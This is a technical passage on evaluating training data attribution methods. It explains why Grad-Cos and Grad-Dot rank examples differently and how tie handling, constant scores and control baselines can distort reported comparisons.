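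LDS as used here measures changes in loss, which may not correspond to visible changes in an image. Lin and colleagues removed 1,000 random training images, retrained, and regenerated 60 images from the same starting noise. The pixel distance between the old and new images had a correlation of only 0.257 with the change in loss, and 0.485 with the change in the model's noise predictions. The choice of ground truth can also change which method looks better. On generated CIFAR-2 images, D-TRAK had a higher LDS than the patch method (18.8 against 15.9), but removing the patch method's 1,000 top-ranked images changed the pixels more than removing D-TRAK's.

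Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, estimate how much removing a training image would change the model's output around the generated image, instead of using the loss as the target. They also normalise parts of the gradient within each layer and at each noise level, because gradients from very noisy inputs could otherwise dominate the total. Dividing once by the length of the averaged gradient would not remove that imbalance. Lin and colleagues found that rescaling the gradients before averaging over timesteps improved both DAS and D-TRAK, so normalisation can help diffusion models even though Grad-Cos does no better than Grad-Dot.

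### Agreement between methods

Two methods can do equally well on a test while ranking different examples highest. On Llama-3.1-8B, Grad-Cos and feature cosine had nearly the same recall for false facts, 0.626 and 0.625. But Schoenegger and Roth found low agreement between gradient-based and representation-based methods, so similar recall is weak evidence that the two found the same examples. Feature cosine takes less computation, but that alone doesn't make it a safe substitute for Grad-Cos.

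### Why the better score changes

Either score can perform better on the same gradients. Suppose, for example, that the test gradient comes from an unsafe answer and has length 1, and the training set contains two unsafe and two ordinary examples.

| Training example | Gradient length | Grad-Cos | Grad-Dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe answer 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
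| Ordinary chat 1 | 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary chat 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Grad-Cos ranks every unsafe answer above all the other examples. Grad-Dot has an average precision of only 0.58 on this task, and it ranks an ordinary example first because that example has a very long gradient. Grad-Dot is better at predicting the effect of a little further training. Its ranking is correct to first order, while the Grad-Cos ranking has a correlation of only 0.2 with the true one (derivation).

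The experiments of Wei and colleagues measure how training examples affect the model. An example with a longer gradient changes the parameters more, so cosine similarity, which ignores length, misses part of the effect. In the filtering experiments, the goal is to find unsafe examples, and whether an example is unsafe doesn't depend on how much it changes the model. Differences in gradient length therefore mostly add noise. The same applies to tracing false facts, where the goal is to find the altered examples, whatever their effect.

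Neither cosine similarity nor the dot product consistently does better in retraining experiments. Normalising gradients helped in Hammoudeh and Lowd's removal experiments, where many important examples had small gradients because the model had already learned them. It made no difference to LDS for diffusion models, where the methods that did well were the ones that used curvature. Xia and colleagues measured accuracy after fine-tuning on selected data, and the dot product did worse because it tended to select very short answers.

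Jiao and colleagues attribute the advantage of cosine-based methods to greater stability in language models, citing earlier work. Their results are compatible with this, but they didn't measure gradient lengths or how much the rankings changed between training runs. The larger model's pretraining also differed from that of the smaller ones, and they fine-tuned it with a batch size of 1 instead of 4, so either difference may have contributed to its poor Grad-Dot results. ToxicChat is the clearest exception to their explanation. If its unsafe examples had longer gradients than ordinary chat in the larger model, Grad-Dot would have benefited from length on that dataset, but nobody has published the lengths needed to check this.

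## How to check the baseline and read a comparison with it

Evaluation code can return a reasonable-looking result even when the scores don't rank the training examples, so a results table may not show that the Grad-Cos baseline has failed.

### What metrics return for a constant score

Rank correlation is undefined when every training example has the same score, because the formula divides by the spread of the ranks, which is then zero. Evaluation code may return NaN, record 0 or drop the test example from the average, and this choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose Grad-Cos is constant for 40% of test examples and has a correlation of 0.30 with ground truth for the rest, while a new method has 0.25 for both groups. Grad-Cos averages 0.18 if the undefined cases are recorded as 0, which is below the new method's 0.25, but 0.30 if they are dropped (derivation). Readers therefore need to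 know both the correlation where it is defined and the share of test examples where it isn't.

LDS fails in the same way when all scores are equal, because equal-sized subsets then have equal summed scores. If the scores differ only by rounding errors, the sums may differ slightly, and the code returns a correlation with those errors. For one test example and 50 subsets, a correlation with pure noise is typically about 0.14 above or below zero (derivation). If the subsets differ in size, the sum of a constant positive score is proportional to subset size. Models trained on more data usually have a lower loss, so a constant score can get an LDS well away from zero (derivation).

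A constant score gets an AUC of 0.5 if the code splits ties evenly. If the code treats all tied examples as one block, the score's average precision equals the base rate, which is the share of training examples that are relevant. But some code starts the precision-recall curve at a precision of 1 and joins its points with straight lines, which makes the area halfway between 1 and the base rate. With 1% of examples relevant, a constant score would then get 0.505 instead of 0.01 (derivation).

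When every training example has the same score, the result of top-k retrieval depends on how the code breaks ties. A stable sort keeps the examples in file order. The table shows the results for ten training examples that all score 1, two of which are relevant (derivation).

| Order of the tied items | Relevant items in the top two | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| File order, relevant items first | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
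| File order, relevant items last | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Random order, averaged over all orders | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Ties treated as one block | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The same scores look perfect if the relevant items come first in the file and useless if they come last. Sorting in ascending order and then reversing the list swaps these two results. This could easily happen, because appending planted examples to a clean dataset puts all the relevant items at the end of the file.

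Average precision also has two possible values for chance. A random order sometimes puts a relevant item first, which raises the average to 0.37. Random scores would therefore beat a constant baseline if the code treats tied scores as a block. The gap is small for long lists. With 100 relevant items among 10,000, random order gives 0.0109 on average and a tied block gives 0.01 (derivation).

Mishandled ties have distorted published results in knowledge graph completion, where a model fills in the missing part of a fact, such as the city where a person was born, by ranking thousands of candidate answers. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth et al., 2019) found that the evaluation code for several models placed the correct answer above every candidate with the same score. A model that gave every candidate the same score would have got a perfect result. CapsE's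 published mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.523 to 0.150 when the researchers placed the correct answer at random among the ties. ConvE, an older model with almost no ties, stayed at about 0.32, so it was the better of the two. The ties in CapsE came from its ReLU units, which set 92% of the activations the researchers examined to zero.

*Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) lists five ways to rank a tied item: best, average, random, file order and worst. Sun and colleagues recommend random order. For top-k precision, one can calculate the average over all random orders directly. If $a$ examples score above the tied block and $r$ of them are relevant, and the block contains $t$ examples of which $s$ are relevant, the expected precision is

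$$\frac{r+(k-a)\,s/t}{k}\qquad\text{(derivation)},$$

provided the list of $k$ ends inside the block. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* uses a tie-aware precision. One of its baselines gives the same score to every episode from the part of training that contains the planted behaviour. Its precision there matches the base rate to four decimal places in all three runs, as it should.

### Checks to run before the comparison

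The easiest check is to count the distinct scores for each test example, along with any zero gradients and NaNs. If there is only one distinct score, the score is constant, and if there are only as many as there are classes, it is probably group-only. Rounding errors can make identical cosines look different, so it helps to count again after rounding to about six digits. It also helps to compare a few training gradients with themselves, which should give a cosine of 1. A clearly lower value means the code adds a constant to the denominator or compares two different kinds of vector.

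A second check compares the spread of the scores with their errors. For rounding, the relevant size is the spacing of the number format. For a random projection to $k$ dimensions, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt k$ if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Let $V$ be the variance of the projected scores for one test example. A new random projection should then give scores that have a correlation of about

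$$1-\frac{1}{kV}\qquad\text{(derivation)}$$

with the old ones. With 16,384 dimensions, a standard deviation of 0.02 implies a correlation of 0.85, but a standard deviation of 0.009 implies only 0.25. Most of the ranking would then change with the projection.

Pairs that should be unrelated give an estimate of the noise. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* used 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither a benchmark nor a format class. The disattenuated cosines of these pairs had a standard deviation of 0.008 and a maximum of 0.03, so the researchers treated any cosine within 0.02 of zero as no similarity. Such a cutoff applies only to the averages and model it came from. Scores for single pairs of examples vary much more.

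The third check correlates the rankings for different test examples. An average correlation near 1 means the score gives nearly the same list every time. *quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) is a toolkit for evaluating attribution methods. Its PyPI description includes a related measure, top-k cardinality, which counts the distinct training examples in the top-k lists for all test examples. With 100 test examples and lists of ten, the count is 10 if the lists are identical and 1,000 if they never overlap. Random scores over 10,000 training examples would give about 952 (derivation). A low count indicates a fixed list, but a high count can't distinguish a good score from noise. A fixed list can also be correct, as when two hard phrases dominated the further-training results for film reviews.

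To detect a group-only score, one can split the variance of the scores into a part between groups and a part within them. The share between groups is

$$\frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar a_c-\bar a)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of training examples in group $c$, $\bar a_c$ is their average score and $\bar a$ is the overall average. For random scores, the expected share is $(C-1)/(N-1)$ with $C$ groups and $N$ examples, or about 0.0009 for ten classes and 10,000 examples (derivation). Suppose instead that three training examples in the test example's class score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, and three in another class score −0.12, −0.10 and −0.08. The share is then 99.9%. The other 0.1% may still rank the examples within each class correctly, since neural collapse can leave real structure in very small differences. If the within-class order changes with a new projection or training seed,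 it is mostly noise.

The last check is the model randomization test, which repeats the scoring on an untrained model and compares the two sets of scores. Both models should use the same label for the test example, because otherwise a score based only on label agreement can pass the test. Hanawa and colleagues treated average correlations between −0.088 and 0.088 as consistent with zero.

A score that correlates highly with an untrained model's scores may still be useful. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed TRAK scores for the language model GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. The LDS, measured against retrained versions of the fine-tuned model, was 0.182 with gradients from before fine-tuning and 0.161 with gradients from after. In smaller experiments, TRAK, influence functions and TracIn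 did better than chance even on randomly initialised networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradients can point in useful directions before training. It therefore makes sense to run the ground-truth test on the untrained model's scores too. If they do just as well, the test gives no evidence that the score uses what the model learned.

### Control scores

A score can pass these checks just because it reflects some simple property. Control scores measure how well one such property does alone on the same test.

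| Control | Examples it ranks first | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | Any | The method does better than chance |
| Label agreement | Those with the test example's label, in random order | It adds information to the labels |
| Format match | Those in the test example's answer format, in random order | It adds information to the format |
| Gradient length | Those with the longest gradients, whatever the test example | Comparing them with the test example helps |
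| Feature cosine | Those with the most similar features | The gradients add information to the activations |
| Grad-Dot | Those with the largest gradient dot product | The method's change to the dot product helps |

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) includes a label control called "Random". For each of 100 correctly classified test examples, the experiment removed up to a given number of top-ranked training examples and retrained the model, then counted how many of the test examples were misclassified after retraining. The control instead removed random training examples from the test example's own class. Removing random cat images should harm the recognition of cats more than removing random images from all classes, so this control is harder to beat than random scores. It also takes a lot of compute, because 100 test examples, six removal sizes and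 three seeds required 1,800 retrainings.

The gradient length control changed the conclusion of *Which Rollout Taught It That?* The table shows each score's precision in finding the episodes where the researchers had rewarded a planted word. Precision can't reach 1 because all episodes in a training step share one gradient.

| Score | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
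| Gradient length only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Best possible | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

The cosine did more than four times as well as chance, but gradient length, which doesn't use the planted word, did better in two of the three runs. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt, and if they all get the same reward, they contribute no gradient. Rewarding the planted word created differences in reward between responses, so the steps that contained the word tended to have longer gradients.

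Some tasks need their own control. After the model had learned the planted word, responses without it were unusual, so the probability the model gave a response was a good predictor of whether it contained the word. In the third run, this probability separated the two kinds of response with an AUC of 0.724, compared with 0.652 for the plain cosine. When the researchers compared gradients within groups of responses and adjusted for probability, the cosine had AUCs of 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, and gradient length had 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737, so a single run could have favoured either score. Generating new responses from the second model lowered the cosine's AUC from 0.624 to 0.526.

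If the gradient score uses labels, feature cosine should use them too, by searching only the training examples with the test example's label. Features from an unrelated model are also a useful control. Liu and colleagues found that image encoders unrelated to the generator under study still returned plausible training images, and that methods differed relatively little at the top of their rankings. Plausible matches can therefore come from visual similarity alone. For finding unsafe text, a language model that classifies each example directly may be a more relevant control. Jiao and colleagues report that such classifiers can match or beat attribution methods in some applications.

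Researchers rarely include a format control, although *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* recommends one. The control needs only a rule that sorts answers by format. The test data should contain relevant examples in other formats, because otherwise the control may score so high that no method can beat it.

### What a win or a loss supports

Beating a constant score shows at most that a method does better than chance, and even random scores can beat a constant score when the metric is tie-aware average precision and the list is short.

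A method can also beat random scores just by favoring training examples with the test example's label. Suppose 1,000 training examples fall into ten equal classes, and the 20 that affect a prediction most all have the test example's label. The expected precision for the top 20 is 2% for random scores and 20% for label agreement (derivation). A method that reaches 20% is therefore ten times as precise as random scores but no more precise than label agreement.

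No method can beat label agreement on a class-retrieval test, because label agreement is always right there. The test doesn't measure how well a method ranks examples within a class, so a method that loses to a group-only score may still rank them better. Comparing the two within classes requires a different test, such as ranking only the training examples that share the test example's label.

LDS needs an adjustment for the same reason. In a balanced dataset of 5,000 examples and ten classes, a random half contains 250 examples of a given class on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. A score based on label agreement can get a positive LDS from this variation alone. If every subset has the same number of examples from each class, that score has the same sum over every subset, so the labels can no longer contribute (derivation).

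*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* shows that a comparison with the baseline can depend on whether scores are averaged across prompts or specific to one. In its removal test for the highest average scores, TRAK's choices lowered the likelihood of the generated music 13% to 175% further than Grad-Dot's, depending on the model. A second test used scores for individual prompts, after subtracting the overall average and the average for a cluster of similar outputs. It measured how much further the likelihood fell for a prompt's own outputs than for others in the same cluster. TRAK still did better in all four models, but only by 4% to 23% (derivation). Most of its advantage in the first test therefore doesn't carry over to explaining a single song.

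An AUC well below 0.5 often means that the code has the wrong sign, for instance by treating a rise in loss as a rise in output quality. If a method does worse than gradient length, its comparison with the test example may be adding noise. If it does worse than a working Grad-Cos baseline on a retraining test, that suggests the extra computation isn't worthwhile for that model and dataset.

How much an improvement over the baseline means depends on the noise in the LDS. *dattri* (2024), a library of attribution methods, repeated its LDS measurements with five trained models and again with five collections of subsets. The error bars were small except for methods with an LDS near zero. A poor baseline's LDS may therefore be especially uncertain, which makes the ratio of a new method's LDS to it a bad summary. Evaluating both methods on the same retrained models and reporting the difference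 for each test example avoids some of this noise. Vary and colleagues found that estimating the retraining noise gives the accuracy of a standard five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings, which leaves more computation for such comparisons.

### When to repair, replace or omit the baseline

Grad-Cos is worth repairing when the failure comes from a choice its definition leaves open. If the last layer of a binary classifier gives only the cosine between features, up to a sign, adding earlier layers can supply new information. If all gradients share a strong direction, centring the training and test gradients can remove it. If a residual rounds to zero, using gradients of the output instead of the loss can still give a defined cosine. However, output gradients don't depend on the label, so two identical images with opposite labels would score 1.

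No single choice of layers worked for every model that Vitel and Chhabra tested. They propose a noise detection rate, based on how well the scores identify deliberately planted wrong labels. This rate predicted the results of retraining better than gradient cancellation did, so it could help choose layers without retraining. Anyone who uses it should choose the layers on one set of examples and run the comparison on another.

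Some failures of Grad-Cos can't be fixed without switching to another measure. For a model with a single parameter, Grad-Dot is a better baseline. A self-influence test for mislabelled data should use the squared gradient length or the loss. For a frozen network with a new two-class layer and no bias, label-restricted feature cosine can replace last-layer Grad-Cos, since listing both would count the same baseline twice.

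The gradients may also be unavailable because the model is private, in which case another model can stand in for it. Zhang and colleagues attributed the predictions of a ResNet-9 image network with TRAK scores from other networks trained on the same data. A separately trained ResNet-9 gave an LDS of 0.32, and one with a quarter of the parameters gave 0.28. A ResNet-18, which has more than twice as many parameters as the original ResNet-9, gave only 0.10. The results table should therefore name any substitute model used to compute the baseline, since a low score may reflect the choice of substitute.

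If Grad-Cos can't rank the examples and no repair suits the question, the results table should list it as "not applicable" and give the reason. An entry of 0 looks like a measured failure, and if the row is missing, readers might assume that nobody tried the baseline. If the score fails for only some test examples, the table should state how many and also compare all methods on the rest.

### Whether a repaired baseline is a new method

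One objection to modifying Grad-Cos is that it is useful as a baseline because it is simple and the same in every paper. Once researchers choose its layers, subtract a mean and change the gradients, they have a new method with several settings. If an attribution method loses to this new method, that is little evidence about how it compares with plain Grad-Cos. With enough settings to try, one of them may also win by chance.

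Grad-Cos began as a repair of Grad-Dot. Hanawa and colleagues describe dividing by length as a way to repair scores based on dot products, and the same step turns influence functions into a version of RelatIF. The effect of the repair varied widely. On CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, it raised the class-retrieval rate of the Fisher kernel, another curvature-weighted dot product, from 20% to 93%. A change of that size can matter as much as the choice between two named methods. For influence functions on the same network, the rate rose only from 10% to 12%.

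The objection is strongest when researchers choose a repair by its result on the final test, and weak when the algebra already shows that the original score is constant and points to a remedy, such as adding the omitted layers. Correcting a division by zero doesn't create a new method. In the other cases, it is fairest to report the original and repaired scores under separate names, choose the repair before looking at the ground truth, and tune the baseline and the new method equally. If the new method beats the original score but not the repaired one, its advantage may come entirely from the extra layers or the centring.
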